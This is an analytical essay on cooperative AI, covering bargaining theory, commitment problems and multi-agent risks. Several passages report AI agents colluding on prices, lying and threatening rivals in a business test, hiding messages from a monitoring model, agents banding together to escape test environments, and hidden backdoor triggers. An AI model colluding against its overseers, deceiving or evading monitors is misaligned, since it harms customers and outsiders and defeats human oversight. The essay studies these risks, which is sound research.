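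In their main example, each value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer's value is higher half the time, by one third on average, so the possible gains from trade average 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. The best procedure produces a sale only when the buyer's value is higher by at least one quarter. This happens 9/32 of the time, with an average gain of one half. The parties therefore gain 9/64 on average, a figure Kang and Vondrák (2019) also give in *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade*. They lose about 16 per cent of the possible gains, and 44 per cent of the worthwhile sales never happen.

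One procedure that does this well is for the buyer and seller to name a price at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. If values range from $0 to $1,000, then in equilibrium the seller asks for two thirds of her value plus $250, and the buyer offers two thirds of his plus about $83. If the object is worth $400 to her and $600 to him, she asks for $517 and he offers $483, so they don't trade and miss a gain of $200. Neither has made a mistake, because each named the best price given how the other bargains.

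The textbook chapter *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* explains the underlying difficulty. A buyer who expects to keep only part of the gain from a trade has a reason to understate his value. A procedure must give him the whole gain, which is 1/6 on average, to make honesty his best policy. The same is true of the seller, so the procedure would have to pay out twice what the trade produces, and an outsider would have to cover the missing 1/6.

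More intelligent bargainers cannot avoid the limit Myerson and Satterthwaite found by inventing a better procedure. They showed that any equilibrium of any bargaining game has the same results as one in which both parties honestly report their values to a broker, who then applies fixed rules. Their limit on brokers therefore applies to every procedure, including longer conversations and Dafoe's sealed room if the delegates inside can only talk.

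It does not cover delegates that can inspect each other, because inspection removes the private information. Inspection would give them a real advantage over human negotiators, but it reveals only what is inside the delegate. If Ana tells her agent that the van is worth $500 more to her than it is, Ben's agent could examine every part of Ana's agent and find only the exaggerated figure. For inspection to reveal the true value, Ana would have to give her agent access to her bookings and bank account and let it judge for itself what the van is worth to her.

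Capability can also reduce the loss by making the parties more predictable. Suppose both sides' agents could work out from public data whether each value lay in the upper or lower half of the range. If the seller's value was in the lower half and the buyer's in the upper, they could trade at 0.5 every time. If both were in the same half, they would face the original problem over half the range. The overall loss would fall from about 16 per cent of the possible gains to about 4 per cent. Better prediction would reduce it further, but some loss would remain as long as the parties kept any relevant secrets.

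The theorem also has exceptions. If the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile sale. According to the textbook chapter, the loss per person shrinks towards zero as more buyers and sellers join the market. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that even with one buyer and one seller, the best procedure always secures at least half of the possible gains when the two values are independent, and that no higher guarantee is possible. Earlier results had put the guarantee between 32 and 74 per cent.

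The theorem therefore rules out perfect cooperation between parties with secrets, but it leaves room for great improvement. Losing a sixth of the gains from trading used vans would be tolerable, but a failed bargain between armed states can mean war.

### Commitments that collide

Clifton argues that capable AGIs could fight even if they could disclose information and make binding commitments, because they might commit to demands that turn out to be incompatible.

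Suppose both sides in Fearon's $100 example can bind themselves to fight unless they get $60. If only one does so, the other accepts $40, because war is worth only $30 to it. If neither does, they split the money evenly. If *q* is the chance that the other side has already bound itself, committing is worth 60 − 30*q* on average and staying flexible is worth 50 − 10*q*. Committing is therefore better when *q* is below one half. So two rational parties that each think the other will probably stay flexible will both commit, and go to war.

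Better commitment technology makes this problem worse. Clifton's 2020 agenda compares the problem to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, so each has a reason to do it first. AI systems might similarly race to make commitments before thinking carefully about what others would do.

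Clifton's partial remedy is to make commitments conditional on each other. Both sides could add a clause under which they settle conflicting demands by a second procedure, and conflicting choices of that procedure by a third. This should make war less likely, though each side might still insist on a procedure that favours it. Dafoe and Clifton are both interested in giving AI more power to commit, but Clifton warns that partly improving this power could do harm, because actors whose threats were more credible might make more of them.

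An agent's preferences, such as spite in Clifton's example, can also shrink the range of peaceful bargains. Suppose each side in Fearon's example subtracts half of the other's payoff from its own. A then values a share of *x* dollars at *x* − 0.5(100 − *x*) and war at 30 − 15 = 15, so it prefers peace only if it gets more than about $43. The same is true of B, so the range shrinks from $40 to about $13. If each side subtracts the other's whole payoff, no split is better for both than war.

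Clifton notes that training could produce a spiteful agent, though nobody would set out to build one. If developers keep the agents that score highest relative to their opponents, an agent can succeed by giving up some of its own score to lower everyone else's. Greater capability would not correct this, because the agent would prefer to fight.

### Opaque minds and hidden triggers

Dafoe himself has doubts about how well AI systems would understand each other. People share a biology and much of their culture, can often read each other's faces, and want a fairly limited range of things. Democracies can learn about each other from their newspapers. AI systems might have much stranger goals and be harder to understand. Clifton adds in a 2020 research agenda that AI systems lack evolved signals, such as visible anger, that help make human threats and promises believable.

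Dafoe's example of an unfamiliar goal is an AI that values each extra dollar as much as the last and would bet everything on a coin toss, which few people would do. This would make bargaining harder, but less so than he suggests. Fearon's bargaining range still exists when both parties are indifferent to risk, as they are in the $100 example. It disappears only if a party's liking for risk outweighs the cost of war.

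AI systems are opaque, but researchers may learn to read them far better than anyone can read a person. Dafoe asks why a party to a negotiation would let the other side read its agent's neurons. One answer is Clifton's sealed copies, which could allow an inspection that reveals only the terms of a bargain. Two agents built on the same company's model might also understand each other better than two people do, although their owners' instructions could still be secret.

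Hidden triggers are a more serious objection. A developer can train a model to behave normally until it encounters a particular phrase or situation, and then completely differently. Such a backdoor undermines most of the devices described above. A copy could pass thousands of tests that don't include the trigger. An inspector might read the model's internal workings correctly and still miss the one small part that reverses their meaning. People can deceive too, but Dafoe thinks it is hard for a person to switch goals and personality so completely.

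The best available answer is for the two sides to build a third agent together, because neither would have to trust a model that the other had made in private. But either side could still try to hide a trigger in the shared project, so the plan depends on detecting triggers. Greater capability makes triggers easier both to hide and to find, and theory does not establish which effect will be larger.

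Conflict between AI systems and people is harder to prevent than conflict among AI systems, because a person cannot submit source code or send a copy for testing. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's approach to this case and concludes that failures of information and commitment are especially likely. AI capabilities are hard to measure, AI systems are hard to interpret, and the two sides may analyse the same information differently. Rapid gains in AI capability would also create the problem of the shifting balance of power, because humanity would expect to become the weaker side.

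### Which abilities come first

Even if AGIs could eventually solve all these problems, they might fight before they were able to solve them. Clifton points out that an AI may become able to start a destructive conflict well before it can examine a rival's inner workings or design a trustworthy successor. During that period, it might be little better than people at solving problems of information and commitment.

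An AI that could build a more transparent successor might also delay doing so. The work could take time and resources, and a rival that spent its own on weapons would gain an advantage. Each side could then refuse to go first, even if it would prefer that both become transparent. They would need transparency in order to cooperate, but could build it safely only if they were already cooperating.

Clifton suspects that even very advanced systems would face some limits. A complex civilisation's willingness to fight may depend on so many factors that the only way to determine it is to run computationally intensive simulations of the civilisation. Confirming that the civilisation has disclosed everything relevant may be just as hard.

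In his answer to Wiblin, Dafoe agreed that some cooperative skill would arrive by default, as he thinks some alignment would, but he wants AI systems to have more of that skill by the time they become powerful.

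## The case for cultivating cooperative skill deliberately

Dafoe is betting that people who work on cooperative skill now can give AI systems more of it at each level of capability than the systems would have by default.

Suppose governments start letting AI agents negotiate arms agreements in 2029, and general progress alone would make the agents good at it by 2031. Research that made them good at it two years sooner would eliminate the whole dangerous period, even though they would have gained the skill anyway. The same speedup would matter little for a skill that nobody needed until 2040.

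Dafoe compares cultivating cooperative skill to safety research. One of his examples in the 80,000 Hours interview is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Researchers worried about AGI developed it, and it then helped make chatbots good products. Dafoe thinks that without any safety research, the market might have demanded a solution perhaps two years later. He concludes that anyone adding to the effort should look for problems the market will not solve in time. He calls a solution to such a problem a "seatbelt" for AGI. His example of a problem that needs one is an AI system hiding its misalignment, which might first happen just as AI becomes dangerous.

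Another reason to start early is that cooperation depends on established vocabularies, norms and protocols, and society could get stuck with bad ones as AI systems spread (Dafoe et al., 2020). If thousands of companies adopted a negotiation protocol that let agents state only a price, Ana's agent could not use it to propose a later handover of the van, however skilled it was.

Dafoe also wants benchmarks, standard tests that let developers compare their systems. He describes a benchmark for cooperative skill as a kind of public good, because one group can build it and many others can compete on it. A benchmark might also help the market work, because the test's designer, unlike Ana, knows what each side would accept and so which deals an agent missed.

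### From a workshop paper to a foundation

The programme began with the 2020 paper, which Dafoe and seven co-authors prepared for a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. On 4 May 2021, Dafoe and five others published a follow-up commentary in *Nature*. According to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), they believed that cooperative intelligence was unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research. Dafoe later took the milder view that almost any AI programme should produce some of it. The argument from timing still holds, since it requires only that the skill would otherwise come too late.

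The commentary also announced the Cooperative AI Foundation, with $15 million from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit concerned with future generations. When choosing what to support, the foundation asks whether somebody would probably do the work anyway. It also aims for "differential progress", meaning faster progress on abilities that raise welfare in many settings than on those that are equally useful for deception or threats.

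In *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities (High Priority)*, written for its 2025 grants, the Cooperative AI Foundation invites researchers to define particular capabilities, argue whether AI systems should have them, and measure them in leading models. The Foundation expects to fund work on where capabilities come from only if the work aims at general conclusions about cause and effect, such as which feature of an agent's training produces a given capability. Applicants must also explain why their results should hold for more advanced agents in complex settings.

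In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli explains why another prisoner's dilemma study would not provide this. Language models have probably seen the game in training, and their choices can change with its wording. A model may also cooperate only because it is bad at pursuing its own goals, in which case a model that was better at pursuing them might stop cooperating. Tilli would rather study one property at a time, establishing how it affects the results of interactions and how much of it a given agent has. As an example of the first, she cites a finding by Piatti and colleagues that agents achieve more sustainable outcomes when they consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did.

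The Cooperative AI Foundation's latest funding is narrower than Dafoe's original proposal. In June 2026, its *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* offered up to $10 million for research on the safety of large populations of agents with different owners. The Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* excludes work that mainly raises agents' capabilities, including general cooperative ones, without a clear safety motivation. It also excludes methods for making individual agents more cooperative if researchers test them only on single agents or pairs.

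The Cooperative AI Foundation originally gave priority to improvements over the next 10 to 20 years or longer. In *Chief Executive Officer* (2026), an advertisement for its first chief executive, it said that advanced agents were entering society much sooner than it had foreseen, and that even its basic understanding of cooperative AI might have to change. Faster progress strengthens the argument from timing, because the market has less time to supply the missing skill. But researchers also have less time, which favours work that can produce results within a few years.

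### Whether customers would pay for it anyway

The best objection to Dafoe's argument is that companies that run enough negotiations to compare agents will pay for cooperative skill anyway. Reinforcement learning from human feedback seems to support this objection, since Dafoe himself estimates that the market would have demanded something like it within a few years.

Dafoe can reply that a few years might matter a great deal, and that the market responds to what customers need now. Consumers don't need an agent that can prove to a rival power that it will keep a treaty. The Cooperative AI Foundation expects market forces to solve some problems of interacting agents but not others, and its *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* asks applicants to identify the market, coordination or incentive failure that their work addresses.

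Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) offer another reply in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*. They accept that competition can produce cooperation, but only where the same parties meet repeatedly, can recognise each other, and can punish bad behaviour before it does too much damage. AI agents often deal anonymously or through intermediaries, and a developer can retrain an agent or relaunch it under another name, so its reputation may not follow it. Their evidence is less convincing than this argument. They cite language-model agents that set prices for competing sellers and ended up charging more than a competitive market would allow. The sellers did better than they would have by competing, so if anything the example shows agents cooperating, at their customers' expense, without being trained to.

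The market objection is persuasive for van sales and supply contracts, where buyers can compare results and failures do little harm. It is much weaker for rare, very high-stakes disputes, because nobody can learn from thousands of failed negotiations between nuclear powers. Dafoe's argument therefore supports early work on a fairly narrow set of skills better than it supports raising cooperative skill in general.

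One way to test Dafoe's argument is to compare models of similar general capability from developers who did and did not work on cooperation. If the models did equally well on hard cooperation problems, including ones no customer yet pays to solve, the early work would have made no difference. It would also count against the argument if specially trained models were ahead at first but the next ordinary model always caught up within months.

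### Training for a world that does not respond

Dafoe worries that cooperative skill will come too late. Trivedi and colleagues doubt that the usual way of building AI will produce cooperation at all, even if it produces superintelligence. They call a system solipsistic, after the view that only one's own mind exists, if its developers build it as though no one else would react to it. Joel Leibo co-wrote both papers, so their argument isn't fully independent of Dafoe's.

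Their first premise is that training treats the world as fixed. A model learns from text that doesn't change in response to it. Developers then tune it against a frozen reward model (a program that scores answers) and test it on benchmarks that stay the same however it behaves. Other agents appear throughout as patterns to predict.

The second premise is that deployment changes how others behave. Students reorganise their studying around an AI tutor. Job applicants rewrite their CVs to suit screening software, and recruiters then change what they look for. Other companies retrain their AI systems in response. In one of the paper's scenarios, junior radiologists learn from scans that an AI has annotated, while senior ones get out of practice, until neither can catch the errors the AI misses.

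The system's picture of other people and agents therefore goes out of date, partly because of the system's own arrival. Trivedi and colleagues call the resulting loss of performance the train-test-deploy gap.

They also argue that optimisation can undermine itself. When developers improve a system a little, the effect on its real performance has two parts:

change in real performance = direct gain + effect of others' responses

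If an update raises a system's score on past data by 3 points but leads others to change their behaviour in ways that lower its performance by 5, the system performs 2 points worse in practice despite its higher test score. The more aggressively a system exploits a pattern in people's behaviour, the more reason they have to change that behaviour.

The proof assumes that others' responses hurt the system by more than it gains directly. That is realistic for a trading program exploiting its rivals' habits. In the stag hunt, however, a partner who learns that an agent reliably hunts stag will start hunting stag too, and both will gain. The proof shows that exploitation can backfire, but it does not show that a system trained on fixed data cannot cooperate.

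### How an agent can tip a society into a worse equilibrium

The rest of the argument concerns equilibrium selection, which is how a group ends up in one stable pattern of behaviour when several are possible. Trivedi and colleagues define cooperation as the process by which a society selects good equilibria and avoids bad ones. On this definition, cooperation is a property of a whole society and cannot be one agent's skill.

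In one imagined scenario, AI booking agents in San Francisco in 2027 reserve tables their users may never need. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and at the end of the evening, restaurants that are officially full have empty tables.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Each diner can make one booking or hoard, which means booking several tables and later cancelling all but one. Hoarding improves a diner's chance of a table, but cancelling by hand is a nuisance worth 10 points. An AI agent removes the nuisance. The table gives the value of the evening to one diner:

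| Share of diners who hoard | One booking | Hoarding by hand | Hoarding with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95 | 90 | 100 |
| 15% | 86 | 87 | 97 |
| 100% | 35 | 70 | 80 |

Before the AI service launches, there are two equilibria, one in which everybody makes a single booking and one in which everybody hoards. Suppose the city starts in the first, which is better for diners. The service learns from past records that hoarding would be worth 100 to its users, compared with 95 for a single booking. It launches, attracts 15 per cent of diners and hoards for all of them. Hoarding by hand is now slightly better than making one booking, so other diners take it up, which makes single bookings even worse, until everybody hoards. The service's users then get 80 and everyone else gets 70, so everyone is worse off than before the launch.

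Shutting the service down would not undo the damage. Even if all its users went back to single bookings, the other 85 per cent would be hoarding, and would get 73 for continuing but only 44 for stopping.

### What they want built instead

Trivedi and colleagues want tests in which the other parties change their behaviour in response to the system. A test of the booking service would need simulated diners who could start hoarding and restaurants that could start overbooking. These changes would have to be strategic, since random ones would reveal little. Testers would also have to decide how far the partners reason about the system's reasoning about them, state which kind of equilibrium they were measuring, and make scores comparable across different sets of partners. They find no existing approach that does all of this. Their work also gives a reason for caution about Dafoe's benchmarks,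 because a fixed benchmark would be another target that does not respond to the system.

They want developers to treat institutions as part of the design. In the example, a cancellation fee worth more than 5 points would have made a single booking the best choice for the service's users at launch. Trivedi and colleagues suggest, among other things, online markets for agents in which the rules for bidding and reputation are themselves learned.

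They also want AI to offer people options and leave decisions to them, and they want evaluations to track how AI affects people's skills. If a system weakens radiologists' judgement, those radiologists will be worse partners for later systems.

### Whether a capable learner could adapt

The best objection to this argument is that a capable system can revise the assumptions it had at launch. A booking agent could detect within a day that tables were running out. A language model can change its approach during a conversation in response to a partner's reply, and its developers can retrain it on data from the previous month.

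The paper answers a slightly different objection, that a sufficiently capable system could predict everyone's reactions in advance. It argues that large-scale deployment creates unprecedented situations, and that people change their behaviour once they know a system is predicting it. It cites financial markets, which remain unpredictable over long periods despite decades of increasingly sophisticated modelling. But a trader can make a good deal today without knowing next year's prices, and even if all these points hold, a system could still learn after the event.

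They add that even successful prediction would not be enough. People accept laws and markets partly because they can take part in them and challenge the results, and they may resist a system that imposes even a correct decision. This is a good reason not to let an AI choose an equilibrium for everyone, but it doesn't show that a capable AI would be bad at cooperating if people took part.

The booking example suggests a better reply. Once everybody is hoarding, an agent that adapts perfectly will keep hoarding, because hoarding gives its user 80 and a single booking gives 35. Adapting keeps the agent's beliefs up to date but doesn't move anyone back to the better equilibrium.

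Foresight could have prevented the problem. A single service that understood the consequences would have stuck to single bookings, since 95 is better than 80. But if the same users were spread across fifteen competing services, each with 1 per cent of diners, each service would gain by hoarding, and its choice would rarely determine whether the equilibrium was good or bad. The services would need a fee or an agreement, and somebody to propose it. The paper does not show that a model trained in the usual way would be unable to do so, and such a model's training data includes a great deal about fees and agreements.

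Trivedi and colleagues also cite experiments by Akata and colleagues, published in 2025, in which language models retaliated unforgivingly in repeated games and failed at some games that required coordination. They argue that if scale were enough, such failures should diminish as models improve. The models in those experiments are now several generations old, so the results cannot show whether they have diminished.

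Researchers could test the paper's reasoning by taking a series of increasingly capable models, all trained in the usual way, and placing each among partners who keep adjusting to it. If the more capable models brought their groups to better equilibria, the paper would be wrong about scale. Higher scores for the models themselves would not be enough, since a booking agent could raise its own score for a while by learning to hoard sooner.

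## The case that greater cooperative skill can do harm

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Lewis Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups of AI agents into three kinds. Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but choose actions that don't fit together. In one of their experiments, driving agents built on GPT-3.5 were trained on either American or Indian traffic rules. When the two kinds met, they failed to clear a path for an emergency vehicle in 31 of 40 trials, compared with 2 of 40 for agents without that training. Conflict happens when agents with partly different goals reach an outcome even though another would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none, so the term covers overfishing as well as war. Collusion happens when agents cooperate in ways people don't want.

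Greater cooperative skill should reduce miscoordination and conflict, but it makes collusion easier. Hammond and colleagues expect general progress in AI to reduce miscoordination too, but warn that it could worsen both conflict and collusion.

### People outside the agreement

Cooperation moves the members of a group towards their own Pareto frontier, but as Dafoe pointed out in the 80,000 Hours interview, people outside the group may end up better or worse off. Students who share answers in an exam all get better marks. Dafoe and colleagues add that reputation systems on hidden websites help criminals cooperate.

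Some outsiders may be too slow to make an offer in time. Suppose Carla would pay up to $10,000 for Ana's van at the end of the month, but she has no agent and reads her messages in the evening. Ana's and Ben's agents settle on $8,400 before lunch. Carla misses the chance to buy the van, and Ana loses too, because a sale to Carla at $9,000 would have given each of them a gain of $1,000.

Ana's agent therefore has some reason to wait for slow buyers. But if a buyer like Carla comes along only one day in twenty, waiting a day is worth about $30 to Ana, which is less than the roughly $40 she loses on average from a one-in-ten risk that Ben buys another van in the meantime. As more buyers use agents, waiting for a person will be worthwhile less often.

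Dafoe worries that if AI systems cooperate far better with each other than with people, people could be left behind as trading partners and as decision makers. Wiblin compared this to the position of farm animals, whose suffering on factory farms may outweigh everything people gained from industrial civilisation. He thought animals were an unusual case because they cannot negotiate at all. People can negotiate if they have agents that stay loyal to them, so the danger to people depends heavily on alignment and on who can afford an agent.

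### Sellers who stop competing

When sellers in a market agree on a price, their customers are outside the agreement. Suppose three sellers each pay $10 per item, and a hundred customers want one each. The most these customers would pay is spread evenly between $10 and $20. If the sellers undercut one another until the price reaches $10, every customer buys. If they agree on $15, the price that maximizes their total profit, only half do.

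| | Price of $10 | Price of $15 |
|---|---|---|
| Items sold | 100 | 50 |
| Sellers' profit | $0 | $250 |
| Customers' gain | $500 | $125 |
| Total | $500 | $375 |

The agreement costs customers $375 and earns the sellers $250. The other $125 is lost because 50 people who would have paid more than the item cost do not buy it. A test of cooperative skill that counted only the sellers' results would score the agreement as a success.

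Each seller is tempted to cheat, because charging a cent less than $15 would bring in almost the whole $250 in that round instead of a third of it. If the price then falls to $10 for good, the cheater profits only once, so keeping the agreement is better when the chance of another round is above two thirds. With eight sellers, the chance has to be above seven eighths.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a test in a similar market, where three to eight agents sold goods that cost all of them the same and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they colluded quickly. One pointed out in the first round that a price war would only hurt everyone's margins, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without any direct channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny by watching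 a public listings board.

The result with the private channel is strong evidence, because the agents wrote down what they were doing. The other result is harder to interpret, because sellers with the same costs who compete fiercely will also end up charging the same price, equal to their cost. Anthropic calls the matching prices collusion but does not report how far they were above cost.

Programs simpler than today's AI agents have probably colluded in real markets. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Assad and colleagues, as described by Hammond and colleagues, found that the algorithms raised margins by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors and by 9 per cent across all markets with any competition. These programs could not hold a conversation, so keeping today's agents unskilled at cooperation would not prevent collusion. Skill matters more where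 an agreement is hard to reach, for example among many sellers with different costs.

### AI systems that check one another

Many plans for making AI safe use some AI systems to watch others. In one arrangement that Dafoe described, several overseers vote on whether an agent has misbehaved. Suppose each of three overseers misses one violation in ten. If their mistakes are independent, a majority will miss 2.8 per cent of violations. If the overseers are copies that make the same mistakes, they will miss 10 per cent. If they conspire with the agent, they can let every violation pass, and tests run before the conspiracy would still show a miss rate of 2.8 per cent.

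Hammond and colleagues point out that such schemes rely on the systems having different objectives. They also describe a 2024 experiment by Motwani and colleagues, in which one model hid a message for another in innocent-looking text while an equally capable model watched. GPT-4 got its message through undetected 26 per cent of the time and GPT-3.5 did so 18 per cent of the time, while the older GPT-2 showed no ability to do it. The researchers had told the models to hide messages, so the results don't show whether they would do so unprompted. All these models are now old, but the more capable ones hid messages more successfully.

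Eric Drexler argues that developers can prevent AI systems from colluding fairly easily by restricting how they communicate and by giving them different designs, training data and objectives. Restricting communication now looks less dependable, because several incidents in 2026 involved agents coordinating without permission. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI labs could no longer guarantee that agents would not band together and escape their test environments.

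Cooperative skill could also help the overseers. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* suggests that AI systems that cooperate well would be better at restraining a power-seeking one. Two overseers that had each seen half the evidence of a plot could uncover it by sharing what they had seen. But they would need a communication channel to do this, and they could use the same channel to conspire.

### Agents that gave up their own task

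Overseers are easier to trust if each one mainly pursues its own score, because developers can then reward it for exposing the others. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (November 2026) reported that some agents in the Hugging Face incident, which METR had investigated in August, gave up their own chances of success to help their group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) confirms that agents with separate tasks ran experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, because the results would be useful to the others.

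The sacrifice was often smaller than it sounds. Some agents acting as recruiters looked for volunteers with little budget left, and many volunteers already believed they could not pass. One volunteer agreed to an experiment, tried to delay it for two hours, and apparently went ahead after another agent urged it to honour its commitment. But at least one agent still had a very large budget and hesitated to give this up. It agreed after others pressed it and it concluded that its own prospects might be close to zero anyway.

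In a large group, very little concern for others is enough to produce this behaviour. Suppose an agent has a 2 per cent chance of passing, and giving it up would raise the chances of 200 others by one percentage point each. The agent would lose 0.02 expected passes and the others would gain 2 in total. It should therefore volunteer if it gives each of the others more than 1 per cent of the weight it gives itself.

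Nobody has established why the agents behaved this way. Sociologist Or Rubin of Tel Aviv University suggested to i24NEWS that the agents might be too agreeable to resist pressure, might have absorbed human examples of self-sacrifice, or might have learned the behavior from training that rewards a shared result. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI blames part of the agents' deference on training them to work under another agent's direction.

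Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to read most of the records, and it was one of the two models whose agents had taken part. They warn that this model may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. Even so, the case makes it risky to assume that an overseer will expose its peers just because doing so raises its score.

### The same abilities used for threats and deception

The Cooperative AI Foundation accepts that the ability to understand others is useful for deception as well as cooperation. Ana's agent has to work out what Ben wants before it can propose the later handover. If it also works out that Ben is afraid of losing the van, it can push him towards his limit of $8,800 by inventing a rival buyer.

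The power to make binding promises can help an extortionist. Hammond and colleagues give the example of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Suppose the files are worth $10,000 and the criminal demands $4,000. A victim who sees only a 30 per cent chance of getting the files back will refuse, because the expected return is $3,000, less than the ransom. If the criminal can make a binding promise to return the files, the victim will pay. Both are then better off than if the victim had refused, so in a narrow sense they have solved a cooperation problem. But the victim is $4,000 worse off than before the attack, and the promise has made the crime profitable.

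Punishment is even harder to separate from coercion, because cooperation often depends on coercion. In the prisoner's dilemma, a neutral court can make both players cooperate by imposing a fine of 3 points for defecting. But if only A can impose the fine, and only on B, A can announce that it will defect and will fine B for defecting. B then gets 0 by cooperating and 1 − 3 = −2 by defecting, so B cooperates and A gets 5. Dafoe and colleagues listed this dependence on coercion among the downsides of their programme in 2020.

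### Whether the gains outweigh the harm

Dafoe replies that raising everyone's cooperative skill will probably do more good than harm. Criminals and cartels will get better at cooperating, but so will everyone else, and he expects more mutual gains than antisocial ones. He compares this to trade. Two people who start trading may drop their previous partners, but everyone in a global economy is looking for the role that suits them best, and he thinks trade eventually benefits virtually everyone.

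Trade has this effect partly because a partner who is dropped can look for another. A cartel works by taking that option away. In the pricing example, customers could not avoid the $15 price by going to another seller, and the total gain fell from $500 to $375.

Dafoe could answer that the customers need cooperative skill too. If they all had capable agents, they could jointly offer the sellers $300 to bring the price back down to $10. The sellers would then have $300 instead of $250, and the customers would have $200 instead of $125. The total would return to $500, so wider cooperation does undo the waste in this example. But the customers would still have less than the $500 they had when nobody was skilled enough to collude. They are also harder to organise than the sellers, because there are a hundred of them and only three sellers.

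The trade analogy therefore supports Dafoe's claim about the total benefit better than his claim that virtually everyone will benefit. Even the claim about the total requires that those who would lose can join the bargain, which animals and people without agents cannot do.

The analogy with trade is also weak for AI oversight, because trade produces many modest gains and losses that can offset one another, whereas a single successful conspiracy among powerful AI systems might be irreversible. Besides the trade analogy, Dafoe thinks global coordination matters so much that it is worth betting on more cooperatively skilled AI, and he wants research into the possible harms at the top of the agenda. He calls the hypothesis that more cooperative skill is beneficial "probably true", but nobody has yet tested it on whole populations of AI agents.

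### Differential development

Developers could rely less on Dafoe's bet by using the Cooperative AI Foundation's principle of differential progress, also called differential development, to choose which abilities to improve. The abilities they favour may still do some harm. If one line of research would make agents 10 per cent better at finding fair deals and 2 per cent better at extortion, and another would improve both by 10 per cent, developers should prefer the first.

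Hammond and colleagues suggest several candidates. One is the ability to disclose private information selectively, with a guarantee that disclosure won't leave the agent worse off. Another is the ability to renegotiate commitments fairly when circumstances change, which would make a mistaken threat less dangerous. They also favour giving each agent a unique identifier so that it can build a reputation. An agent could earn a reputation for carrying out threats, but it would have to accept the losses from carrying them out and escape punishment afterwards.

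Tools that support cooperation could also serve a cartel. Sellers who could prove their costs to each other would find it easier to agree on a price, and identifiers would help them recognise a seller who had cheated before.

Training an agent to resist exploitation may also do harm, even though it protects the agent's owner. Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, it lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses. Anthropic also blamed training specific to business tasks, so the case does not isolate the cause. The behaviour disappeared when the company left the training out of Claude Opus 4.8, but this also removed the source of the owner's protection.

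Nobody has shown that the helpful and harmful uses of cooperative skill can be separated in general. Hammond and colleagues say that separating them entirely will not usually be possible. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), which introduced a benchmark meant to spur progress in cooperation, left open how to build cooperative abilities without enabling AI systems to collude against their overseers. The Cooperative AI Foundation has funded work by Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University in 2025 and 2026 to develop ways of measuring coercive abilities, including some that are also needed for cooperation.

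In a convincing demonstration, researchers would train only one of two copies of a model in a candidate ability, then test both on finding fair deals and on deception, extortion and price-fixing. The trained copy would have to improve much more at finding fair deals than at the other three, and keep that advantage after further training.

*Cooperative AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers some reassurance by arguing that other developers are already building the dangerous abilities, so the field's main job is to study them and steer their use. This is in some tension with Dafoe's case for starting early. If research on cooperation gives AI systems an ability two years sooner, it also brings forward the harmful uses of that ability, unless somebody finds a way to separate them from the beneficial ones.

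Some cooperative abilities may be impossible to separate into helpful and harmful kinds. Keeping an agreement takes the same skill whether the agreement is to hand over a van or to hold a price at $15, and the price agreement is harmful only because of its effect on other people. Developers could train an agent to look for such effects and refuse agreements that hurt outsiders, but this would change the agent's disposition as well as its skill.

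## Measuring cooperation across many partners and situations

Researchers need a way to measure cooperative skill before they can settle whether it grows with capability or whether training can raise it. The simplest test, counting an agent's points in one game with one partner, would reveal little about that skill, as the prisoner's dilemma shows.

Suppose three agents each play ten rounds with the payoffs used earlier. One always cooperates and one always defects. The third plays tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying its partner's last move. Their partners follow the same three strategies.

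| Agent tested | Partner plays tit for tat | Partner always defects | Partner always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Always defect | 14 | 10 | 50 |
| Tit for tat | 30 | 9 | 30 |

Against tit for tat, the constant defector gets 5 points in the first round but only 1 in each of the other nine, because tit for tat then defects too. Tit for tat gets 9 points in the same match, with none in the first round, when it cooperates, and 1 in each round after that.

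In a test with only a tit-for-tat partner, the defector would score lowest and the other two agents would tie. With either of the other partners alone, the defector would score highest.

Averaging over partners does not fix this by itself, because the choice of partners can decide which strategy wins. If all three partners count equally, the totals are 60 for always cooperating, 74 for always defecting and 69 for tit for tat, so always defecting still wins. Without the partner who always cooperates, the totals are 30, 24 and 39, and tit for tat wins. More generally, if *t*, *d* and *c* are the shares of partners who play tit for tat, always defect and always cooperate, tit for tat beats always defecting only when 16*t* is greater than *d* + 20*c*.

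The defector's 50 points against the constant cooperator are also a poor sign of cooperative skill, since its partner gets nothing and would have got 30 from either of the other agents. Adding the partners' points to the agent's own creates the opposite problem, because the constant cooperator then comes first even though it lets a defector exploit it ten times in a row. The joint totals over the three matches are 170 for always cooperating, 143 for tit for tat and 93 for always defecting.

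### Melting Pot and its loopholes

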